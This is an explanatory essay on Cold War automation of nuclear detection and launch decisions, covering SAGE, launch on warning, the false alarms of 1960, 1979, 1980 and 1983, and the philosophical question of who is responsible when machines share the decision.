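# Automated nuclear decisions in the Cold War and the question of human responsibility

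## Which nuclear decisions can a machine take over, and what does responsibility mean?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave computers part of the work of detecting, assessing and answering a nuclear attack. The systems ranged from SAGE, an American air-defence network begun in the early 1950s, to Perimeter, a Soviet system that by several accounts could send the order to retaliate after the leadership had died. The recorded reasons for automation were to act faster, keep command working under attack, make threats believable and, in some cases, guard against particular people who were not trusted. Critics added that a machine lets the people behind it escape responsibility. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of nuclear strategy and a clear understanding of what "responsibility" means.

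### Deterrence and the half-hour attack

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. For the threat to work, enough of the victim's nuclear forces must survive the attack to retaliate. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. The threat also needs credibility, which is how likely the threatened side thinks the other side is to carry it out.

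In a Soviet attack on the United States around 1980, intercontinental missiles would have taken about half an hour to fly from their silos to the American missile fields in the middle of the country, according to *MX Missile Basing*, a study the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress in 1981. Missiles from submarines near the coast would have reached Washington in 5 to 10 minutes and the central states in 8 to 15. The Office assumed that these submarine missiles were too few and too inaccurate to be the main threat to hardened silos. But they could wreck command bunkers and communications, so an attacker could hit the people who give the launch order well before hitting the silos.

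In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1985) treated communications as no less important than warheads. He pointed out that deterrence depends on a country being able to get orders to its forces after losing its capital. Submarines at sea could wait for those orders. Missiles in silos posed a harder choice. A country could ride out the attack and hope that enough of them survived, or launch them before the enemy warheads landed. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded.

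Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research body, show that American officials argued about launch on warning from the start. Before the new warning radars were ready, planners on the National Security Council staff observed that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile, and thought it "essential" to avoid firing missiles on a false alarm. The radars, which entered service in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' notice. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a senator that this was long enough to assess the warning, confer with the President, send the order and launch the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. Yet a witness remembered him telling a general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office, even if that required 10,000 missiles to make sure enough survived. McNamara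 could consistently hold that launching on warning was feasible but unwise. By the late 1970s, launch on warning nevertheless had a place in American strategy.

More missiles and better radios do not settle whether a threat to retaliate is credible. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that deterrence presupposes a near-certain response, but conceded that nobody could tell from the forces deployed whether the United States would choose to retaliate. A president whose country had been destroyed might see no point in retaliating, even with a working arsenal. The attacker therefore has to guess at a person's choice, or at the behaviour of whatever replaces that choice.

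### Five steps from sensor to silo

The response to an attack has five steps: detect, assess, decide, transmit the order, and launch. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes the current American procedure for a Russian attack minute by minute. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, and his timeline covers the same half-hour that constrained Cold War planners.

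| Step | Minutes after enemy launch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1, then 10–15 | Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motors; ground radars later find the missiles in mid-flight |
| Assess | by 4, then 10–15 | Warning teams state no, medium or high confidence in the threat; computers later update the predicted targets |
| Decide | 4–17 | Officers notify and brief the President, who has from about minute 10 to minute 17 to deliberate |
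| Transmit | 17–20 | The President states a choice and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon war room sends a short coded order |
| Launch | 20–27 | Crews check the codes, target and unlock the missiles, and fire them |

Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil between minutes 27 and 30.

The Pentagon divides the work slightly differently. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reproduces its list of five functions, which combines detection and assessment and adds strike planning and force management. Planning matters here because it lets people decide on a response long before there is anything to respond to.

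Estimates differ on how much of the half-hour the President would get to decide. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes for deliberation, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, and NTI, a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear risk, estimates two or three at best. All of these figures assume that the President wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. A president willing to absorb the attack before responding has longer, if he or she survives and can still communicate with the forces.

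Engineers can automate each step separately, and some are much easier to automate than others. Detection was mechanical almost by definition, since no human eye can watch for rocket plumes from a high orbit. Assessment is harder to automate fully. Computers can count launches and project where the warheads will fall, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that early satellite data would not show whether the Soviets had deliberately spared certain targets, which would be a clue to their intentions. A person or a rule has to interpret what the attack means.

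Transmitting orders is well suited to automation. Carter described a method in which the President reads the command into a tape recorder and a rocket carries the recorder high enough to broadcast to the forces. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, list communication rockets and rapid retargeting among the command functions that states have already automated. At launch, crews check a code and start a sequence that then runs automatically.

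The Office of Technology Assessment described how even the decision on how to respond could be automated. It presented the scheme as a logical possibility and did not suggest that anyone planned to adopt it. The President would decide in advance how to respond to each pattern of warning data. Crews in airborne command posts would then carry out the matching response unless the President vetoed or changed it. Encryption could hide the instructions from the crews. To guard against spies, the instructions might set only the probability of each response, and the probabilities could change from day to day. Alternatively, the whole set of instructions could be "wired into" the missile force, with no crew involved.

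None of this needs an intelligent machine, only a list of if-then rules. Horowitz and colleagues call this type of program "first wave" artificial intelligence, and it has run in nuclear operations for decades. The outcome still depends on the President's judgement, but he or she exercised it earlier, about an attack that was then hypothetical.

Calling a nuclear system "automated" therefore explains very little unless one knows which steps the machines perform and to what extent. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article in a radical scientists' magazine, claimed that launch on warning would leave the decision to attack "entirely to machines", but added that the version most often considered gave the President a yes-or-no choice. That choice is still a human decision. In the Office of Technology Assessment's illustrations of a launch under attack, the order also usually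 comes from the national leadership, at about minute 20. The critics did have a point, however, because choosing between two prepared answers within a few minutes leaves rather little room for judgment. "Semi-automatic" is the more accurate term for a system in which machines perform some steps and at least one step still needs a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish degrees of human involvement by what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete the action unless a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts for some period without supervision.

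These labels fit single steps better than whole systems, and even for a single step they can change during an attack. Under the scheme of advance instructions, the President is on the loop while he or she is alive and the line is working. If a submarine missile hits Washington at minute 10, the President is out of the loop, though nobody has altered the machine. The airborne crew are in the loop if the system needs them to act, but they cannot judge the instructions because they cannot read them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it unclear whether such an arrangement would amount to delegating command.

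It also described an alternative to automating the decision if the president is killed, in which the authority to launch passes to the crew of a surviving command post. This is a form of pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances. A government that fears losing its leaders can therefore either trust officers to judge the situation when it comes or decide the response beforehand.

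A nuclear state wants both positive and negative control over its weapons. Positive control ensures that an authorised order is carried out, and negative control ensures that nothing happens without one. Carter summed up negative control as "Do not shoot until told". Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that nobody can fully achieve both at once. Machines can help with either. A coded lock stops an officer from using a weapon without an order, while an automatic relay transmits an order when the officers who would pass it on are dead or out of reach.

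American policy today favours keeping people involved in nuclear decisions. Hays quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise does not specify how much that person must check the machine's output. Horowitz and colleagues warn that even operators with the final say can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

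### What it means to be responsible

Arguments about machines and responsibility often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsibility". In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, the philosopher Nicole Vincent separates six concepts and traces several common disputes to confusion among them. Three senses are enough to discuss most of the nuclear case.

A person or thing can be responsible for a harm simply by causing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breaking down, though nobody blames the gasket. A computer that sends a launch signal is responsible for the resulting deaths in at least this sense, and so are the technician who installed it and the enemy whose missiles triggered it.

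A person can also be responsible for something because of the office they hold. A doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs whether or not anything has gone wrong, and an American president is responsible in the same forward-looking way for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. A president who slept through a warning of attack would fail in this responsibility even without launching anything.

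Responsibility can also mean deserving blame. In the Encyclopedia's example, people who hold a captain responsible for a shipwreck know that it had many other causes, but they single out the captain as the one who ought to answer for it. Philosophers usually blame someone only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or could have known, what he or she was doing. The blamed party must also have the abilities an agent needs before anyone can properly hold it responsible, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a blog that summarises Vincent's scheme, calls capacity-responsibility. A Cold War computer running if-then rules had none of these abilities, so any blame had to fall on people or on nobody.

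In a shipwreck, all three senses of responsibility usually apply to the same person, but in nuclear command they can apply to different people. A missile officer who turns a key on a valid order helps cause mass death, though he doesn't hold the office responsible for the decision. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he could have known and refused. An engineer who knowingly left a fault in the warning software may deserve a great deal of blame if it leads to a war ten years after she retires.

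Feeling responsible is different from holding a responsible office or deserving blame. Remorse is an appropriate response to deserved blame, but the two don't always occur together. A duty officer who passed on an honest report that turned out to be false might be tormented for life, though no one could fairly blame him, while a planner who approved a reckless rule might feel no remorse. The feeling matters practically because it can make a person hesitate, and a procedure can weaken it without changing who holds the office or who deserves blame.

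Suppose a president fixed the responses in advance, an attack then killed him, and the wired-in rule fired the missiles. The rule caused the launch, and deciding on nuclear use had been the president's job. Whether he deserved blame is a real philosophical question, but nobody at the top was left to feel responsible.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

Three claims about these systems sound alike and need different evidence.

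One possible explanation for automation is that governments trusted machines where they did not trust people. The evidence would be design documents, orders and testimony from those who built and ran the systems. This evidence is hard to interpret because a machine may have been used only for its speed. If a computer took over a calculation because a room full of clerks could not finish it in fifteen minutes, we cannot infer that anyone doubted the clerks' loyalty or nerve. A clearer case would be a step that a person could have done in time but that the builders automated anyway, with their reasons on paper. Those reasons matter because an officer might make mistakes, fire without orders, or refuse to fire when ordered, and each worry leads to a different device. Horowitz and colleagues suggest a political version, in which a regime afraid of a coup automates its forces so that a few trusted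 people can keep control.

A stronger claim is that governments built the machines in order to remove moral responsibility. This claim is about purpose, so it needs the same kinds of source, but they are likely to contain less evidence for it. Few officials would write down that they wanted a machine to avoid blame, so the absence of such statements is weak evidence either way. Stray remarks are also easy to over-read. The National Security Archive quotes a Carter administration critique of launch under attack, which granted that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The critique objects to haste and would leave the choice with the President, but out of context the remark might be mistaken for a wish to spare him the burden of choosing.

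The record is also incomplete. When the Archive first published its collection in 2001, few Defense Department or Strategic Air Command papers were open, and researchers still have not been able to find one of Blair's own studies because the Pentagon classified it so highly. Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented, so historians rely on interviews with people who had reputations to protect.

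The remaining claim is that the machines take away responsibility whatever their builders intended, so the archives can do little to settle it. The claim could mean that people who work through a machine feel less responsible or check less carefully. Experiments can test this, though no laboratory can reproduce a nuclear launch. It could also mean that nobody deserves blame for what an automatic system does. Experiments can't settle that question, which requires moral argument about control, knowledge and choices made in advance. The two versions could easily have different answers, since an operator might feel no responsibility and still be to blame.

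## Why were air defence and attack warning given to computers, and how reliable were they?

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, began as a defence against bombers. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about three years before American intelligence expected one, and it had aircraft that could reach the United States over the Arctic. George Valley, an MIT physicist on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, visited a radar station and was appalled. According to a history of the project published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of it, he found equipment left over from the Second World War, operators with very little training in air defence, and radios that depended on the state of the upper atmosphere, which a nuclear explosion would disturb.

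At a radar station without computers, an operator read an aircraft's position off a screen and passed it by voice to someone who marked it on a board. This was slow, but a defence that let most bombers through had been tolerable against ordinary bombs. Rozee (2015), in the undergraduate thesis *The Air Force Goes Digital*, notes that traditional air defence aimed to shoot down about a tenth of a raid. The engineer Louis Ridenour had pointed out in 1946 that against atomic bombs even shooting down nine-tenths would not be enough, because the few bombers that got through could destroy whole cities.

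Valley described his worries in a letter in November 1949, and from January 1950 he chaired a weekly committee of scientists to address them. The Valley Committee worked out that a Soviet bomber could fly high for most of the journey and drop below the radar beams for roughly the last tenth. Because the horizon limits a ground radar's range, the remedy was to place many radars close together, but their reports then had to be combined while the aircraft were still on their way. The committee wanted a central computer to do this in real time, or fast enough to act on the result, but the computer manufacturers Valley telephoned thought he was a crackpot.

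He found a computer at MIT called Whirlwind, which had been started for a Navy flight simulator and which its sponsor was about to abandon. In September 1950 a radar at Hanscom Field, near Boston, picked up a passing aircraft and sent its signals over a telephone line to Whirlwind, which showed the aircraft's position on its monitor.

### One aircraft's path through SAGE

In the finished system, a computer and its operators shared the work at a "direction centre", a windowless block with the computer on one floor and rows of consoles on another. Lincoln Laboratory's account of the equipment and the operators' duties gives roughly this sequence for a single unknown aircraft.

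| Stage | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radars picked up the aircraft; other equipment turned the signal into digital code and sent it by telephone line | Controlled the filtering that removed clutter |
| Track | The computer combined reports from several radars and kept the position up to date | Pointed a light-sensing "gun" at the blip to start a track, then monitored it |
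| Identify | The computer received flight plans and the replies of friendly aircraft to an electronic challenge | Decided what the aircraft was and labelled it |
| Assign | The computer displayed the situation and alerted air bases and missile batteries | Chose the interceptors |
| Intercept | The computer worked out a course and sent corrections as the target moved | The pilot found the target, attacked and reported back |

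The "semi-automatic" in SAGE's name was accurate. Automation went further in one early trial, in which Whirlwind sent steering commands by data link straight to the autopilot of a B-26, but the pilot still sighted the target before letting the autopilot finish the interception.

An experimental network on Cape Cod was working by September 1953. The first production computer entered service in New Jersey on 1 July 1958, and by full deployment in 1963 the system had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and 3 higher-level combat centres. Each computer weighed 250 tons and used 49,000 vacuum tubes. Engineers installed the computers in pairs so that one could take over from the other, and both were down at the same time for less than four hours a year. The programs had about half a million lines of code. Rozee puts the system's cost at about $10 billion in 1960s dollars, more than the Manhattan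 Project.

SAGE's computers rarely failed, but that did not mean the system could stop bombers. In the first series of full exercises, over the winter of 1955–56, 50 aircraft made runs at Boston, and 24 of the 62 interceptors sent against them succeeded. At best, then, about half the raid was stopped, when Ridenour had thought even nine-tenths too few. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that by 1957 the success rate was close to 100 per cent, provided the number of interceptions stayed within what the system could direct. An attacker would have tried to exceed that number. Rozee writes that SAGE "never worked", because bombers could easily have jammed its radars. The objection about jamming is serious, but the verdict is hard to prove because SAGE never faced a real attack. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* observes that by 1963 the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles,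 which SAGE could not intercept.

### Engineering need or an ideal of control

In *The Closed World*, Edwards (1996) explains the heavy spending on SAGE in a way that doesn't depend on whether it could have stopped a raid. He argues that Cold War computing served an ideal of total central control, in which machines would gather information from everywhere and present it to a commander who could then direct everything. His later German summary, *Eindämmung*, ties this ideal to containment, the policy President Truman announced in 1947, and to the image the word suggests of a sealed container ringed by American military power. SAGE fits this image well, with its chain of radars as the wall and its consoles showing everything inside. *The Closed World* opens with a later example, a command centre in Thailand where technicians in 1968 watched banks of video displays for an American operation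 in the Vietnam War.

A plainer explanation is that a dense network of radars produces more data than people can combine in time. A contributor to SIGCIS, a mailing list for historians of computing, remarks that the idea of replacing manual operators with a computer came "naturally" to various people. The contributor mentions similar digital projects in France, Britain and the Soviet Union, which an American ideology of containment cannot explain.

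The Air Force's reluctance is another difficulty for Edwards. According to Rozee, most of its generals were former pilots who believed in attack and would gladly have spent nothing on continental defence. Many who accepted that they had to buy something preferred a rival system from the University of Michigan, which updated the existing radar defences with analogue equipment and suited the way they already commanded. MIT won through salesmanship, bullying and good connections, and Valley himself said that only a gullible person would think SAGE had won on excellence alone.

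These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The volume of radar data explains why the design included a computer, but not why the government finished the system after missiles had made it outdated. An ideal of total control may be part of the reason. To show this, one would want to find that ideal in the papers of the people who approved the money. The generals Rozee describes seem to have bought the system reluctantly rather than because they believed in the ideal.

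SAGE's builders needed speed and complained of poor training and old equipment, but nothing in this history suggests that they doubted the loyalty or nerve of radar operators. It does record that officers distrusted the computer. For the early-warning line across the Arctic, Lincoln Laboratory supplied radars that sounded an alarm when an aircraft appeared, so that technicians didn't have to watch a usually empty screen around the clock. This is the nearest thing to a doubt about people, but the aim was to post as few of them as possible in the far north.

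According to Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2018), the Air Force started nearly two dozen computerised command systems in the late 1950s, most of them derived in some way from SAGE.

### Launch on warning

Missiles changed the purpose of attack warning. When SAGE tracked a target, a fighter pilot could go and look at it, so a false track only wasted some fuel. A country could not shoot down a missile raid, so if it detected one, it could only get its bombers into the air, move its leaders, or fire its own missiles before they were hit.

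Better sensors made launch on warning more practical. The first ground radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers on false warnings. In 1972 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, began to connect the sensors to a single computer network under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

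Better missiles made launch on warning more tempting. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning 1987), the fullest analysis by a computer scientist of the time, gives the older American Titan II an accuracy of 1,300 metres, meaning that about half its warheads should land within that distance of the target. The figure for the Minuteman III was 280 metres. Soviet missiles had improved similarly. A silo can't move, so each gain in accuracy made it less likely to survive an attack. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads in silos and so had more to fear. From 1983 it also faced the Pershing II, an American missile based in Western Europe that would arrive within 12 minutes of launch. Soviet statements threatened launch on warning in response, though the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that his country was adopting it.

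American officials were deliberately vague about whether they would launch on warning. In 1983 the Reagan administration decided to put its new MX missiles into old silos that Soviet warheads could destroy. When senators questioned the decision, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that the missiles would be vulnerable only if the country chose to ride out an attack, but refused to say whether it would. A commander of the bomber and missile forces had testified that launch on warning was a useful option because the enemy could not be certain about it. But Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told Congress that he considered the forces "operationally geared for launch on warning", because their commanders had little confidence that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. A lawsuit then before a federal court in San Francisco claimed that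 launch on warning was unconstitutional.

The physicist Richard Garwin made the most careful case for the policy. He wanted the capability in reserve, in case American submarines ever became vulnerable. In his plan, if several infrared satellites indicated a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded command would arm them in flight. The country's leaders would only have to confirm that the attack was real, since everything else would be settled beforehand. Garwin calculated that, even with a thousand stray signals a minute, the risk of random electrical noise imitating the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

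Borning accepted the calculation itself but thought it "most misleading", because a stray code is only one of many things that can go wrong. The plan dropped the existing rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree, and the Soviet Union would have seen fifty missiles coming with no way to tell that they were unarmed. Borning also objected to the common suggestion that a country should switch the system on only in a crisis. Those who propose this admit that they distrust the warning system, yet they would start relying on it when a mistake was most dangerous.

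### Four false alarms

The new missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, had barely started work when, on 5 October 1960, NORAD's computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the people who specified how the system should respond had not thought of. No component had broken. Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, which argues against automated launch decisions, says that the Canadian air marshal in command had the warning checked and that it took 15 to 20 minutes to show that it was false. If that figure is right, the check may have taken longer than the notice the radar gave, and real warheads could have landed before it was finished.

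On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a huge Soviet attack. A later release by the National Security Archive puts it at 1,400 missiles. The data came from a simulation. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the same account. Borning also blames human error, but says the mistake was connecting a computer running a test tape to the live system. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. It says that software for testing the computers had "inexplicably" passed into the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure.

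Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, though the President was not aboard. Officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and when they contacted the radar stations they learned that the radars had detected no missiles. The satellites had detected none either. Borning describes a six-minute alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data flowed for three minutes and that it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that no attack was under way.

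A faulty chip caused a false missile warning in June 1980. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. The duty controller ordered about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines, and in Hawaii the Pacific Command's airborne post took off. The senior duty officers at the three centres conferred and doubted the warning because NORAD had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

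NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur, and on 6 June it did. Some bomber crews again started their engines, though a White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that this time the officers did not hold a threat conference. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed messages from NORAD to the other centres. The computer tested the lines by continually sending messages in the same form as an attack warning, but with zero as the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits replaced some of the zeros. The designers had left out the standard checks that catch corrupted messages. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was not certain.

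In a famous story from either the 1979 or the 1980 alarm, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, who told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 collection places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

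The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the popular version of the false alarm of September 1983: a Soviet system malfunctioned and showed American missiles on their way, and "only a doubting overnight officer" prevented a retaliatory launch. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, was on duty at the centre that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. What happened there is known mainly from interviews he gave years later. The system reported one launch, then four more. Within minutes Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles and that the satellite system was new and unproven. He could not be sure until the time when the missiles would have arrived had passed. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

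Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything, so the popular version of the story overstates his role. Soviet over-the-horizon radars backed up the satellites, and a ring of large radars surrounded the country, according to an American defence publication that Borning quotes. The military command and the political leadership would also have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it, and nobody knows whether they would have. But if the officer on duty had reported the alarm as genuine, they would have had only a few minutes to check it, in a year when Soviet leaders feared a first strike, according to the American intelligence review that The World describes.

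### Why good engineering was not enough

Most reviewers of the American alarms concluded that the United States had not come close to firing its missiles, and Borning agreed. The warning procedure had three levels of conference, and the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 reached the second, the Threat Assessment Conference. The highest level, which brings in the President, had never been called. *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, a column by Huessy, a defence consultant who supports land-based missiles, cites a 1980 Senate inquiry that reached the same conclusion.

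Borning worried about what such systems could be trusted to do in future, and he thought better parts would solve only some of the problem. Improvements were certainly possible, since NORAD's main computers were of a 1960s design, and in a 1977 exercise only 38 per cent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command network succeeded. Redundancy, the usual remedy, adds complications of its own. The space shuttle carried four identical flight computers and a fifth as a backup, and a software correction had left a 1-in-67 chance that they would fail to synchronise when switched on. This fault delayed the shuttle's first launch.

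A more serious problem is that the specification, the statement of what a system should do in each circumstance, may be incomplete. A mathematical proof can in principle establish that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification covers everything that could happen. Even if the Thule system had been proved to work as specified, the moon would still have set off the alarm. Designers normally discover such gaps by using a system for a long time in the conditions it was built for. For nuclear command, those conditions include an extreme crisis with both sides on high alert, which no one can arrange as a test. Simulations are of limited help because their designers include only events they have already imagined.

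Thompson drew the strongest conclusion, that a reliable automatic launch system could never be built. He argued that complex systems that work are used as advisers whose output people check, and that a system too fast for anyone to check should not exist. People cannot foresee everything either, but a person who meets something unforeseen may notice that it is odd and look for other evidence, whereas the rule-based programs Thompson had in mind would apply whichever rule matched. His argument is therefore strongest where there is time to look, and launch on warning uses up that time. The missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983 would have left almost none, because it had to hit Soviet missiles within about 90 seconds of a detected launch. It would have relied on between 6 and 10 million lines of software that nobody could test in a real battle.

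Borning was most concerned about a combination of failures during a crisis. He treated the American and Soviet forces as a single system because each side watched the other and reacted. Soviet sensors might have detected the American preparations on 3 June 1980, when engines were started. Officials reported no Soviet response, but when a journalist asked an assistant secretary of defence whether one alert might set off another, he said he would duck the question.

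### Did people save the day?

In 1980 Brown warned President Carter that a different malfunction might well cause another false alert, but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. This is the lesson usually drawn, and there is much truth in it, since in all four cases people doubted the machine and were right.

People had also caused some of the trouble. Someone failed to account for the moon, someone left the error checks out of the messages, and human error may have let the test data through in 1979. False pictures of an attack could also arise without computers. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Russian fleet heading out of the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together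 these might set off NATO's war plan, which then meant a single massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. In the same month as Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner more than two hours after it had entered their airspace, although they had far longer to think than any missile officer would get.

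In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the officers relied largely on other machines to judge the warning. The faults lay in a display and in a message line, while the satellites and radars were reporting correctly, so a telephone call could settle the matter. Other machines also settled a case in which nothing had malfunctioned. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive records that in March 1980 the predicted path of a real Soviet test missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers called a threat conference and ended it five minutes later, once they had established that both missiles in the test had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet side of the Pacific. In these cases, a rule that two independent sensors must agree would have made much of the officers' judgement unnecessary. Thule and Petrov's alarm were harder because the sensor itself was wrong,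 and Petrov had to commit himself before anything else could confirm or refute the alarm.

Most of the false attacks also looked false, which helped people dismiss them. The chip produced numbers that made no sense. The 1979 simulation was designed to resemble a real attack, and it took about twice as long to dismiss. Petrov's reasoning depended on his screens showing only five missiles, and it would not have reassured him if they had shown 1,400.

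The officers' best reason to doubt the alarms of 1979 and 1980 was that nobody expected a war that week. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses a real attack and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm is false about 999 times in 1,000. If the chance is one in a hundred, as it might be in a severe crisis, the same alarm is genuine about nine times in ten. An officer who believed it then would be reasoning well, but he would still be wrong if a faulty chip had caused it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, criticises the official optimism on related grounds. He argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have led to much more dangerous steps if they had come during serious tension or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test. He adds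 that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the fault lay in the design of the whole command system.

The known cases are also a selected sample. If officers had ever believed a false alarm and their country had fired, there would probably be no literature about it, so the surviving stories are bound to be ones in which somebody stopped in time. We can learn little from them about how often people would stop. Even the record of alarms that ended well is incomplete. The Pentagon said that it would not have disclosed the American failures if hints had not leaked to the press, and an alarm on 28 May 1980 remained unknown until 2012. Details of others have come out slowly. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) presents documents on an alarm of 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a submarine missile off Oregon and Brzezinski's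 assistant wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that remained. The Soviet record is thinner still. When Borning published his study in February 1987, more than three years after Petrov's alarm, he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way.

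## Why did Cold War strategists prefer calculation to human judgement?

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 relied partly on judgement. Many of the civilians who had advised the American government on nuclear war since the 1950s hoped to rely on judgement as little as possible. The best-known institution where they worked was the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research organisation in Santa Monica, California.

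### Rules that anyone could apply

In 1952 Merrill Flood, a mathematician at RAND, auctioned a babysitting job to his three teenage children. The job would go to the lowest bidder, but he let them form coalitions, so they could have agreed to keep the price up and share the money. After a week they had agreed on nothing, and one won with a bid of ninety cents, which Flood calculated to be grossly irrational. He thought nations at war made much the same mistake when they failed to split the difference.

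In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues (2013) tell this story to show how much Flood's generation expected from a single theory. They call this generation's outlook Cold War rationality. On this view, a rational decision follows from a finite set of explicit rules that give the same answer whoever applies them. The leading example was game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, wanted the solution of a game to be a set of rules for behaviour in every conceivable situation.

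Rules of this kind are algorithms, like the procedure for long division. A clerk who follows the steps gets the right answer without having any talent for mathematics or knowing what the answer is for. For a long time, people thought little of calculation for this reason. During the nineteenth century it became work for badly paid labourers and then for machines, and Charles Babbage concluded from his own mechanical calculator that even complex computation required little or no intelligence. The Cold War rationalists reversed this judgement and made calculation their model for the highest kind of thinking.

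According to Erickson and colleagues, Cold War theorists shared the assumption that rationality, whatever it turned out to be, would consist of rules. They disagreed about almost everything else. Herbert Simon wanted to describe how people with limited time and knowledge rely on rough shortcuts, while many economists insisted on finding the best possible answer. Morgenstern wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict. By the early 1950s, Flood doubted that game theory applied to much beyond parlour games.

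### Why the rules appealed

The rationalists worried about a war that began through accident, misunderstanding or lunacy. Outbursts, indecision and caprice, in world leaders as much as in the rationalists' own children, also repeatedly challenged their theories. One chapter of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* is titled "Saving the Planet from Nuclear Weapons and the Human Mind", which counts the mind among the dangers. Panic doesn't affect a rule, which works as well at three in the morning, when Brzezinski took his call, as at noon. Experts can also examine a rule years before anyone needs it, which they can't do with a president's state of mind.

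Lack of experience made calculation even more attractive. A general could claim to judge a tank battle because he had fought in some, but nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021), a study of RAND's archives, quotes the mathematician Olaf Helmer as saying that models had to replace real experiments, such as dropping bombs on armies and factories, because those were impossible. In 1954, his colleague Alexander Mood claimed that war games could now solve problems that previously only expert judgement could settle.

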